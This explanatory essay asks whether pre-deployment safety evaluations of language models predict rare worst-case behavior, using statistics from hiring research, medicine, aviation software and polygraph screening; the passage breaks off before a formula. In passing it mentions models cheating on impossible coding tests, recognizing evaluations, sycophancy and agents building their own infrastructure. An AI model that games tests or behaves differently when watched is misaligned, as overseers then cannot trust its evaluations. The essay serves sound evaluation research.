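# Do pre-deployment evaluations predict an AI system's rare worst-case behavior?

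## What it means for a test to predict rare misbehavior

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer runs on an AI model before release to learn how it will behave in use. Most of these models are language models, programs that take in text (a prompt) and generate a reply. Companies and governments rely partly on such tests to make decisions about releases. The tests give some idea of a model's average behavior, but it is harder to tell whether they also predict its tail behavior, the rarest and worst things it does.

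Suppose a model answers 1,000 safety prompts without a bad reply, and people then use it a billion times. If its true failure rate is one reply in 100,000, it had a 99 percent chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and it will still fail about 10,000 times in use. These proportions are realistic, since evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in use process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Test prompts may also differ from what users send. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that results on pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

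### Four kinds of evaluation

The simplest evaluation is a fixed set of prompts, often called a benchmark. The tester runs the model on every prompt and reports the share of unsafe replies. Anyone can run the same prompts on another model, so models are easy to compare, but a precise score can still be hard to interpret. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and called for better probabilistic metrics and for measurement theory to connect the scores to the real world. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which compares five harm benchmarks, concludes that the scores depend on the test protocol and are not intrinsic properties of a model. The five benchmarks measured concrete kinds of harm as intended, but did much worse on harms that depend on norms or context.

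In adversarial search, or red-teaming, people or programs look for prompts that make the model misbehave instead of working from a fixed list. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, automated the search by having one model write 100,000 prompts meant to get instructions for a dangerous substance from another. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but gives little idea of how often ordinary users will encounter it. An unsuccessful search is also weak evidence. Bengio and colleagues point out that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low, and that the outcome depends on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and what tools the model can use.

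In a staged scenario, the tester invents a situation, often with tools and an opportunity to misbehave, and observes what the model does. One such test gives the model an impossible coding task to see whether it cheats to pass the check. Staged scenarios can test for serious acts that seldom come up in ordinary chat. Their weakness is that they are artificial, and the model may detect this.

The newest approach replays real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

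1. Researchers draw a random sample of past conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. A grader, which can be a person but here is another model, labels each reply as containing a given misbehavior or not.
4. The share of labeled replies serves as a forecast of prevalence, the share of conversations in which that misbehavior will occur after release.
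5. After release, the same graders run on real traffic, and the researchers compare the two figures.

Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation, and they analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They distinguish two goals that developers usually pursue at once: stress-testing a model in situations that almost never arise, and estimating how often it will misbehave in normal use. These goals conflict because testers who pick prompts for their difficulty can't tell how often misbehavior will occur in normal use, while testers who sample ordinary traffic can estimate that rate but may never see the hard cases.

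### How personnel psychologists judge a test

Employers face a similar problem when they try to predict misconduct, and personnel psychologists have a standard way to check whether a hiring test works. They call the test score the predictor and the later behavior the criterion. In a predictive study, according to the US Office of Personnel Management's *assessment glossary*, applicants take the test and the employer evaluates their performance later, usually after six months or more on the job. Ideally, the employer ignores the scores when hiring so that the results include low scorers too.

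In a hypothetical example, a warehouse gives 1,000 applicants an honesty questionnaire and hires them all. Within a year, 50 of them steal, so the base rate of theft, meaning how common it is in the group, is 5 percent. The 200 people with the lowest scores include 25 of the thieves, a rate of 12.5 percent, and the remaining 800 include the other 25, a rate of about 3 percent. Low scorers were four times as likely to steal, so the questionnaire does help predict theft, but half the thieves were in the higher-scoring group that the employer would have trusted.

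The validity coefficient summarizes such a result as the correlation between predictor and criterion, which runs from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. In the warehouse example, the correlation between being in the low score group and stealing is 0.17. Even if all 50 thieves had been among the 200 low scorers, it would have been only 0.46, because the other 150 low scorers would have been honest.

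Good hiring tests do not have much higher coefficients. According to the OPM's guidance on assessment strategy, the coefficient for a single test is rarely more than 0.50, and 0.30 or above is useful in most circumstances. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, report an average of 0.42 for structured interviews, the best of the common methods, and 0.31 for integrity tests, which are questionnaires meant to predict dishonest or disruptive conduct. Both averages are for overall job performance, a much broader criterion than theft.

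The coefficient also doesn't show at which scores a test predicts poorly. Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, constructed two artificial data sets of 1,000 people each, D and E, both with a validity of 0.65. In D, people with high test scores all performed well, while low scorers ranged from very bad to very good. In E the pattern was reversed, with performance varying widely among high scorers. An employer who had to avoid disastrous performance could therefore select safely with the test in D but not in E. Allred recommends the expectancy chart, which shows the share of people who succeed or fail at each level of the test. In another of her data sets, with a respectable validity of 0.52, 21 percent of the people in the top score band failed.

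### Ranking and rates

A test can predict misbehavior by ranking candidates or by estimating a rate. A ranking might show which of two job applicants is likelier to steal, or which of two models is likelier to deceive its users. A rate might be how many times in a million conversations a model will deceive its users. Williams and colleagues score their forecasts on both. They use "directional accuracy" to mean whether they correctly forecast that a misbehavior would become more or less common after release. Rate calibration is how close the forecast frequency came to the real one, and they regard it as the more ambitious standard.

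A test can rank models correctly and still get their failure rates wrong. If a test forecasts 1, 2 and 3 failures per million replies for three models and the real figures are 100, 200 and 300, the correlation is a perfect 1.0, but every forecast is too low by a factor of 100. The warehouse would have the opposite problem if it threw away its questionnaire. It would know from experience that about 5 percent of new staff will steal, but not which ones.

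A developer needs a ranking to choose between two versions of a model, but needs a rate to decide whether a model is safe enough for a billion uses, since a model can be better than its predecessor and still cause too many serious failures. Both predictions cover only misbehavior that somebody thought of beforehand. Williams and colleagues therefore also check after release whether an audit finds an important type of misbehavior that was missing from their list.

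### The same average with a different tail

An average score can hide the difference that matters most. Suppose two models each produce a million replies, and a grader rates every reply for harm from 0 to 100.

| Harm rating | Model A, number of replies | Model B, number of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (harmless) | 990,000 | 990,900 |
| 10 (minor) | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 100 (severe) | 0 | 100 |
| Average rating | 0.1 | 0.1 |

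The two models are identical on average, and Model B gives slightly fewer harmful replies overall. But over a billion uses at these rates, Model B would produce 100,000 severe failures and Model A would produce none. A test of 1,000 typical prompts would probably not distinguish them, because it has about a 90 percent chance of drawing no severe reply from Model B.

Severe failures can also be spread across prompts in different ways. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a safe reply nine times and an unsafe one the tenth. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a single reply to it shows the behavior being studied. Model B's 100 severe replies per million could come from every prompt having a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one, or from one prompt in 10,000 producing one every time. The average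 risk is the same, but in the second case an ill-intentioned user who finds the bad prompt can reuse it at will, and a good red team could find it too. Jones and colleagues report that many prompts have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, and that much of the risk in use often comes from the prompts with the highest probabilities.

A larger sample of ordinary traffic is more likely to include a rare failure, but even a very large sample can miss it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has roughly a 10 percent chance of including at least one such failure.

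### Signs and samples

If an AI system's worst behavior seldom shows up in tests, a tester might look for a trait that predicts it. Personnel psychologists have long argued about this strategy. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) describes how Wernimont and Campbell objected in 1968 to tests used as "signs, or indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways". They preferred samples of the behavior itself, on the principle that past performance best predicts future performance. For example, a questionnaire about carefulness is a sign, while a typing test for a typist is a sample.

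Samples have generally predicted job performance well, with exceptions. Smith describes a 1972 study in which maintenance mechanics repaired a gearbox, aligned a motor and did two other typical jobs. Their results correlated with their supervisors' ratings, while none of the written tests showed a statistically significant correlation. But a 1971 study of sewing machine operators used three tasks almost identical to the real work and found correlations with earnings between -0.02 and -0.08. Smith suspects that earnings were a poor measure of performance. Sackett and colleagues conclude that job-specific measures predict better on average than measures of general traits, though their own figure for work samples is 0.33, down from an earlier estimate of 0.54 and barely above the figure for integrity tests. A reply to them, *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), cites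 research that supports matching the trait a test measures to the trait behind the conduct. On that view, a sign can also predict conduct if it measures the right trait.

Language models' self-descriptions, the obvious sign of how they will behave, predicted their advice poorly in one study. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned items from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice, and tested 25 models on them. Models that described themselves as thinking before acting, for example, often recommended the impulsive option.

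In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models. The models' answers to questions about broad personality traits did not predict their behavior. Their answers about a specific behavior correlated with that behavior when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. The correlation averaged 0.40 across tasks on risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions). In separate conversations it disappeared for most models, most sharply for sycophancy. The result for separate conversations is more relevant to a release decision, because a user's conversation will not contain the model's answers to a tester.

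Samples therefore seem to be better predictors than signs for models too, but they are weakest for rare misconduct. Watching a typist for a morning shows how well they type but is unlikely to reveal whether they would embezzle. To see a rare act, a tester has to take an enormous sample or make the act more likely with hostile prompts or a tempting scenario. Making the act more likely means relying partly on signs again, because the tester has to infer how the model behaves in ordinary use from how it behaves under contrived pressure.

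### Hiring a person and releasing a model

Testing a model before deployment resembles hiring in several ways. Employers and developers must both decide before the conduct they care about has happened, using evidence from an artificial setting. Applicants can shade their answers, and models can recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Serious misconduct is rare in both settings, and some of it goes undetected, since employers don't catch every thief and graders miss some bad replies.

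Testing a model also differs from hiring a person in other ways, some of which help the tester. An employer hires a person once and then observes that person for years, whereas a developer releases one set of weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds, and runs it in a vast number of separate conversations. Testers can give the same weights the same prompt 10,000 times, starting fresh each time, and count the bad replies. This lets them measure elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces a bad reply. Employers have no practical way to do the same, because an applicant would remember having heard the question before.

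Copying also increases the harm a fault can do. A dishonest clerk mostly harms one employer, but Bengio and colleagues note that a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application built on it.

When a model fails a test, developers can also train it further until it passes. Job applicants can get coaching too, but employers don't retrain the ones who fail. A model's better score after retraining may reflect familiarity with the test more than any change in its behavior elsewhere. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measurement to Meaning* that training against a measure that misses what developers care about may amount to "teaching to the test".

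The last difference is the number of candidates. A validity coefficient describes a population, and hiring research can draw on thousands of people, while studies of AI models have a few dozen models at most. Taubenfeld and colleagues studied 25, and Kocielnik and colleagues studied 11. With 1,000 independent people, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.36. With 25 models, the interval is about -0.11 to 0.62, which includes both no relation and a stronger one than any common hiring test achieves. Even this interval is too narrow, because models are not independent of one another. In situations where people split evenly over what to do, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that ten models from different families agreed with each other at least 83 percent of the time. Evidence about how models rank is therefore likely to stay limited, while evidence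 about how often a single model misbehaves can come from millions of replies.

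## Probability theory: what a clean test record can prove

The best result a safety test can produce is a clean record, with no bad replies. A clean record limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, though it doesn't show that the rate is zero. Under some strong assumptions, the limit depends only on the number of tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of failing any one test. Its chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

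(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate after n clean tests.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. None of the published series Eypasch checked included a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. But the series were so small that the upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

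If an AI model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, it would fail 3 million times in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 tests aren't enough to show that. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10 million with the same confidence takes about 30 million tests without a failure. Even then, a model that fails exactly 1 in 10 million times has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, so a developer who tests many versions and releases one that passes has weaker evidence than the 95 percent figure suggests.

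The same formula gives the chance that a known kind of failure will show up at least once in testing, as 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the once-in-10-million failure in the example from Williams and colleagues, that chance grows with the size of the test as follows.

| Test conversations | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10-million failure at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 9.5% |
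| 10 million | 63% |
| 30 million | 95% |

In a billion real conversations, the same failure would happen about 100 times. Williams and colleagues tried to rule out only more common failures. They preregistered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003 percent or more. Even if that were true, a new kind could still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

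A clean test record is much more informative about common failures than about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers two possible failure rates, one half the other, and calculates how strongly clean replies to 520 prompts, the number in the well-known AdvBench benchmark, favor the lower rate. For rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the clean record favors the lower one by a factor of about 14. For rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, the factor is 1.003, which is practically no evidence. A single bad reply would favor the higher of those two rates by a factor of almost 2.

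Kaur also shows how a good red team can do better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. These success rates are illustrative, though. To measure the real ones, a red team would need models already known to be dangerous or safe.

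### The Bayesian version

The rule of three does not give the probability that a model is safe. For that, a tester needs a prior, meaning a set of beliefs about the failure rate before testing, which the results then update according to Bayes' theorem. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n clean tests, the chance that the next m uses will all be clean is then:

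(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If m equals n, this probability is slightly over one half. A model that has passed 1,000 tests has about an even chance of getting through another 1,000 uses without a failure, and about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through a billion.

A uniform prior is pessimistic, since it gives even odds that the model fails more than half the time. The obvious remedy is to base the prior on what people already know. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the reaction rate at 1.8 percent, and a uniform prior gives almost the same figure. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients. If a doctor expects the new one to be about as risky, and is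 95 percent sure beforehand that its rate is below 0.75 percent, the upper limit after 167 patients without a serious reaction falls to 0.11 percent.

That limit is 16 times tighter with no extra patients, so most of the reassurance comes from the prior. The choice of prior matters a lot when there are no failures. Winkler and colleagues found that even the priors statisticians use to represent ignorance give very different limits, some of them arbitrarily close to zero. An AI developer could base a prior on the previous model's record, but would need a good reason to think the new model resembles the old one.

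### The argument from safety-critical software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with the software that flies aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

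In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to verify very low failure rates by testing. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, a single copy will run on average for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once cuts the wait to 114 years. Finding and fixing bugs during testing didn't make the method practical, because the remaining bugs were the rarest and took longest to find.

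Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. They asked what an observer would have to believe before a test in order to give the system, after 1,000 hours without failure, an even chance of surviving another million hours. In their most favorable example, the observer already had to put that chance at 46 percent before the test, so the 1,000 clean hours raised it by only four points.

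A strong prior therefore has to come from something other than the test, and Littlewood and Strigini examined the possible sources. One is the developer's track record, but if five earlier products all met the standard and the observer started with no opinion, the expected chance that the sixth will meet it is 6/7, far too low for an airliner. Another is mathematical proof, but a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, though not by the several orders of magnitude required.

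Proving that a program handles some inputs correctly can reduce the testing it needs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about 3 billion clean runs, but far fewer if a proof covers most of the possible inputs. If only one input in 1,000 remains unproven, about 3 million clean runs on those inputs are enough. This approach is promising for conventional code but much harder to apply to a language model, whose behavior depends on billions of learned numbers.

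Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel and collect short replies quickly. Thirty million test replies would be expensive but probably feasible for a large company. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument. They accepted that cheap computing had made very extensive testing possible, and pointed out that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit. But they thought other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test setup and the method of judging answers were completely trustworthy. For language models too, the assumptions behind the arithmetic may be a bigger obstacle than the number of tests.

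### Independence

The rule of three applies only to independent tests, but many test prompts are near-copies of one another. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 prompts consists of 50 requests, each reworded 20 times. If the model handles all 20 versions of a request the same way, the tester has run only 50 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

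Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that even innocent rewrites of a request can change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so real rewordings are not perfect copies. The effective number of tests is therefore between 50 and 1,000, and a tester can't narrow that range without knowing how strongly the replies are correlated.

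Running the same prompt repeatedly doesn't solve this, because it only improves the estimate for that prompt, but it can reveal harmful replies that a single run misses. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When they took the model's single most predictable reply to each, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful answer. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74 percent got at least one. Their paper and one by Jones and colleagues present ways to estimate how likely such rare replies are from smaller samples, but these methods require further assumptions.

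Failures in use can also depend on each other. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Testers often test each step separately, starting the agent at the beginning of that step. If the agent has a 1 percent chance of completing each of two steps, its chance of completing both, with one attempt at each, seems to be 1 in 10,000. But if a hidden condition, present 1 percent of the time, makes every attempt succeed, the chance of completing both is 1 percent.

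How much a clean record proves also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. In one example, an agent fails all ten tests at each of four steps. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports 97.5 percent confidence that its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1 percent. If the agent keeps its progress, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts.

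### Tests drawn from real use

A clean test record limits the likely failure rate only for the mix of situations from which the tester drew the tests. Suppose a model passes a million tests. Its failure rate in those situations is probably below 3 in a million. But if one real conversation in 1,000 is of a kind the tests omitted, and the model fails in 1 percent of those, they add 10 failures per million conversations. More tests of the same kind would lower the limit without revealing any of these failures.

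Large samples of real traffic can have such gaps too. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from developers who connect their own software to the model. Their sample therefore can't put an upper limit on the rate of failures that occur only in the excluded traffic.

Engineers can get around this problem for physical structures by making the tests harder than real use, since a bridge that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal one. Littlewood and Strigini argued that software usually lacks such a scale of stress, because it fails on particular and often obscure combinations of inputs. The same seems true of language models, which may refuse a thousand elaborate attacks and still fail on a plain request that nobody thought to try.

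### A model that does not change

A clean test record is direct evidence only about the version tested. If a developer finds a failure and retrains the model, the new version is untested. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse it might make the system. They thought the only way to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterward without a failure. If the change was small, earlier results are still some evidence about the new version, but how much again depends on the prior.

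Conditions can change even when a model's weights stay the same. Developers revise the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and users find new uses for the model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more during a single model's release than from one model to the next.

The upper limit of 3/n also depends on the grader making no errors. If the grader misses half of all bad replies, the limit doubles to 6/n.

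### Why severity matters

These formulas don't account for how bad a failure is. A limit of 0.3 percent might be acceptable for rude replies, since 3 million of them in a billion uses would do little lasting damage, but it is useless for an act that could kill thousands of people.

Suppose a developer wants at most a 1 percent chance of even one catastrophic act in a billion uses. The failure rate would have to be about 1 in 100 billion, and supporting that by testing alone would take around 300 billion clean tests. Safety engineers multiply the likelihood of a failure by its severity, but AI benchmarks rarely account for severity. Of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between levels of harm.

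Testers can look for milder versions of a catastrophic act, which are more common and so easier to measure. Kaur notes that a stricter grader, which also flags borderline replies, can make a rare category common enough for a feasible test to detect. But this gives a rate for borderline replies, and the tester still has to work out how often catastrophic ones occur alongside them.

The other option is to avoid depending on such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear plants that barred engineers from assuming safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. Supporting a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands takes only about 30,000 clean tests.

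## Probability theory: base rates, false alarms and cut-off scores

The share of a test's flags that are false alarms depends on how good the test is and how common the misconduct is. If the misconduct is rare enough, most flags from even a good test are false alarms.

### Bayes' theorem for screening

Three numbers determine how far to trust a flag: the base rate (P), the sensitivity, which is the share of guilty cases that the test flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Bayes' theorem combines them into the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are guilty:

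PPV = (P × sensitivity) / (P × sensitivity + (1 − P) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the number of guilty cases that the test flags, and the denominator is the number of all cases it flags. In *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, Vrieze (2016) describes two clinics that use the same medical test, which has a sensitivity of 87.5 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent. A patient who tests positive has an 8 percent chance of having the disease in a clinic where 1 percent of patients have it, and a 74 percent chance in a clinic where 25 percent do.

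The same calculation is simpler in odds. A flag from this test multiplies the odds of guilt by 8.75, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Odds of 1 to 3 become almost 3 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only about 1 to 11.

A test's sensitivity is the share of thieves it catches, and its predictive value is the share of the people it flags who are thieves. People easily confuse the two and assume that a test that catches 90 percent of thieves is right about 90 percent of the people it flags. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen noticed their colleagues making this mistake in the 1950s.

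### When a valid test is worse than no test

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test should lead to more correct decisions than a person could make from the base rate alone. If 95 percent of applicants are honest, an employer who trusts everyone is right 95 percent of the time, so a test has to be right more often than that. Meehl and Rosen complained that reports on tests almost never gave base rates, so readers couldn't tell whether a test met this standard.

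The warehouse questionnaire from the first section fails it. If the warehouse had turned away the 200 lowest scorers, it would have rejected 25 thieves and 175 honest people, and hired the other 25 thieves. That is 200 wrong decisions out of 1,000, compared with 50 for hiring everyone, even though low scorers were four times as likely to steal as the other applicants.

The same thing happened with a real test for predicting which military inductees would later get a psychiatric diagnosis. Revelle (2025) reproduces the 1954 data in *Psychology 405*. The test flagged 49 of the 89 men who were later diagnosed and 79 of the 415 who were not. It classified about 76 percent of the men correctly, while predicting that nobody would be diagnosed would have been correct for about 82 percent.

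Using a test produces fewer errors than assuming everyone is innocent only if more than half of the people it flags are guilty, which means a positive predictive value (PPV) above 50 percent. For an act that one person in 1,000 commits, a test with 90 percent sensitivity would need a false-positive rate below about 0.09 percent, and few psychological tests come close to that.

A stricter cut-off helps when the base rate is low, but the test may still be no more accurate than assigning everyone to the larger group. Vrieze reports results for a scale from the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire. At a base rate of 45 percent, the scale classified 82 percent of people correctly with a cut-off of 90, while assigning everyone to the larger group would have classified 55 percent correctly. At a base rate of 16 percent, the same cut-off classified 74 percent correctly, against 84 percent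 for assigning everyone to the larger group. Raising the cut-off to 100 made the scale only as accurate as that simpler method.

Meehl and Rosen's standard treats all errors as equally bad, so testing for rare disasters is almost impossible to justify under it. This is a reason to weigh the harm from each kind of error separately, as the polygraph debate in the United States shows.

### The polygraph and the rare spy

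The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether polygraphs could find spies among government employees. Its accuracy index is the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen guilty person as more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent one. The index is 0.50 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The council assumed an index of 0.90, which it thought was higher than polygraphs achieve in the field.

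Suppose a test screens 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies (a base rate of 1 in 1,000). A cut-off score that catches 80 percent of the spies also flags about 16 percent of the innocent employees. The test then catches 8 spies and flags about 1,600 innocent employees, or 200 for each spy caught. More than 99 percent of the people it flags are innocent.

Now give the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. It catches 4,000 guilty people and flags about 800 innocent ones, so around 83 percent of those who fail are guilty. The number of false alarms per true one is:

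((1 − P) / P) × (false-positive rate / sensitivity)

The second part is about 0.2 in both groups. The first part is 1 for the suspects and 999 for the employees, so the difference in base rates makes the ratio about 1,000 times worse for the employees. Realistic improvements in accuracy have a much smaller effect. The council therefore warned against assuming that a polygraph that works well in criminal investigations will also work for screening.

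### Where to put the cut-off

An agency can reduce false alarms by flagging only the most suspicious results. In the council's simplest model, the scores of guilty and innocent people follow bell curves of equal width. Under that model, the agency has the following choices for the 10,000 employees.

| Share of spies caught | Spies caught | Innocent employees flagged | Chance that a flagged employee is a spy |
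|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | about 1,600 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5 | about 350 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 2 | about 40 | 5% |

None of the cut-offs in the table is attractive. The first puts hundreds of careers at risk for each spy, and the last misses eight spies out of ten. A better test would improve every row, but moving the cut-off only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

Agencies seemed to prefer lenient cut-off scores. The US Department of Defense reported that 290 of 8,784 people, about 3 percent, gave significant responses or substantive information in its counterintelligence polygraphs. The council inferred that most people who posed serious security threats would pass such a test. It thought Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for about 15 years, would probably have passed three tests in that time, even without trying to beat them.

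Lenient screening may still deter some people or prompt confessions, although the National Research Council found little scientific evidence on deterrence. The council worried more that officials would treat a pass as clearance. With the cut-off in the last row, passing lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250. Even with the strictest cut-off in the table, the chance falls only to about 1 in 4,200, and an employee who passes is unlikely to be a spy mainly because spies are rare to begin with. The council concluded that an agency could end up less secure if it relaxed its other precautions because its staff had passed.

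### From validity to cases caught

Hiring studies usually report a validity coefficient instead of sensitivity and false-positive rates. In 1939, Taylor and Russell published tables that convert one into the other. An employer uses the validity, the base rate and the selection ratio (the share of applicants hired) to look up the share of those hired who will succeed.

A test with a validity of 0.30 can be useful in ordinary hiring. If half of all applicants would do the job well and the employer hires only the top-scoring tenth, the test raises the success rate from 50 percent to about 71 percent. It helps much less when the employer wants to avoid a few bad actors and hire almost everyone else.

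Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 applicants would commit a serious offense and the employer rejects the 10 percent with the worst test scores. The standard calculation assumes that everyone has an underlying tendency to misbehave and that the offenders are the 1 percent with the strongest tendency. It also assumes that this tendency and the test scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve and they have a straight-line relation).

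| Correlation between test and tendency | Bad actors caught, out of 100 | Others rejected | Rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1.00% |
| 0.15 | 19 | 981 | 0.90% |
| 0.30 | 31 | 969 | 0.77% |
| 0.50 | 52 | 948 | 0.53% |

A test whose scores correlate respectably with misbehavior can still miss most of the worst people. The worst 1 percent are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in their tendency to misbehave. If the correlation is 0.30, their test scores average only 0.30 × 2.67, or 0.80 standard deviations, to the risky side of the mean. The employer rejects people who score beyond 1.28 standard deviations, so the typical bad actor gets through. If the correlation is 0.50, their average score is 1.33, just past the cut-off, and the test catches about half of them.

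A stricter cut-off catches more bad actors but also rejects more of the other applicants. With a correlation of 0.30, the employer could catch about 80 percent of the bad actors by rejecting half of all applicants. Even then, 0.40 percent of those accepted would be bad actors, a reduction by a factor of only 2.5.

These figures assume joint normality, which is hardest to check in the tail, where it matters most. The test will catch more of the worst offenders than the table shows if they are a distinct type that it happens to detect well, and fewer if they are better than others at hiding. The calculation also assumes that the correlation applies to all applicants and stays the same after the employer starts using the test.

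The correlation in the table is a latent correlation, between the score and an underlying tendency that nobody observes. Studies of rare acts usually report a lower one, because researchers see only whether a person offended, and reducing a tendency to yes or no lowers the correlation. Revelle shows a latent correlation of 0.40 shrinking to 0.26 when both variables are split in the middle, and to 0.11 when one of them is instead split two standard deviations from the mean. In the hiring example, a latent correlation of 0.30 would appear as a correlation of only about 0.07 between being rejected and being a bad actor. A tiny published correlation for a rare act can therefore come from a moderately good test, and anyone who enters it into the tables without converting it will underestimate how many cases the test catches.

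### False alarms when grading replies

The same arithmetic applies to the graders that label an AI model's replies. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 reply out of 100,000, and the grader catches 90 percent of bad replies but also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. In a million replies, the grader flags 9 of the 10 bad ones and about 100 of the 999,990 harmless ones. The measured rate is about 109 per million, about 11 times the true rate, and only about 8 percent of the flags are correct.

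Classifier errors barely matter when misbehavior is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. Its classifier caught 82.5 percent of vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of safe ones. It flagged 26.1 percent of all skills, and correcting for missed and false detections raised the estimate only to 26.5 percent. If 1 skill in 100,000 were vulnerable, the same classifier would still flag nearly 6 percent of all skills.

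The correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as graders. The measured rate m is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms. With true rate t, sensitivity r and false-positive rate f:

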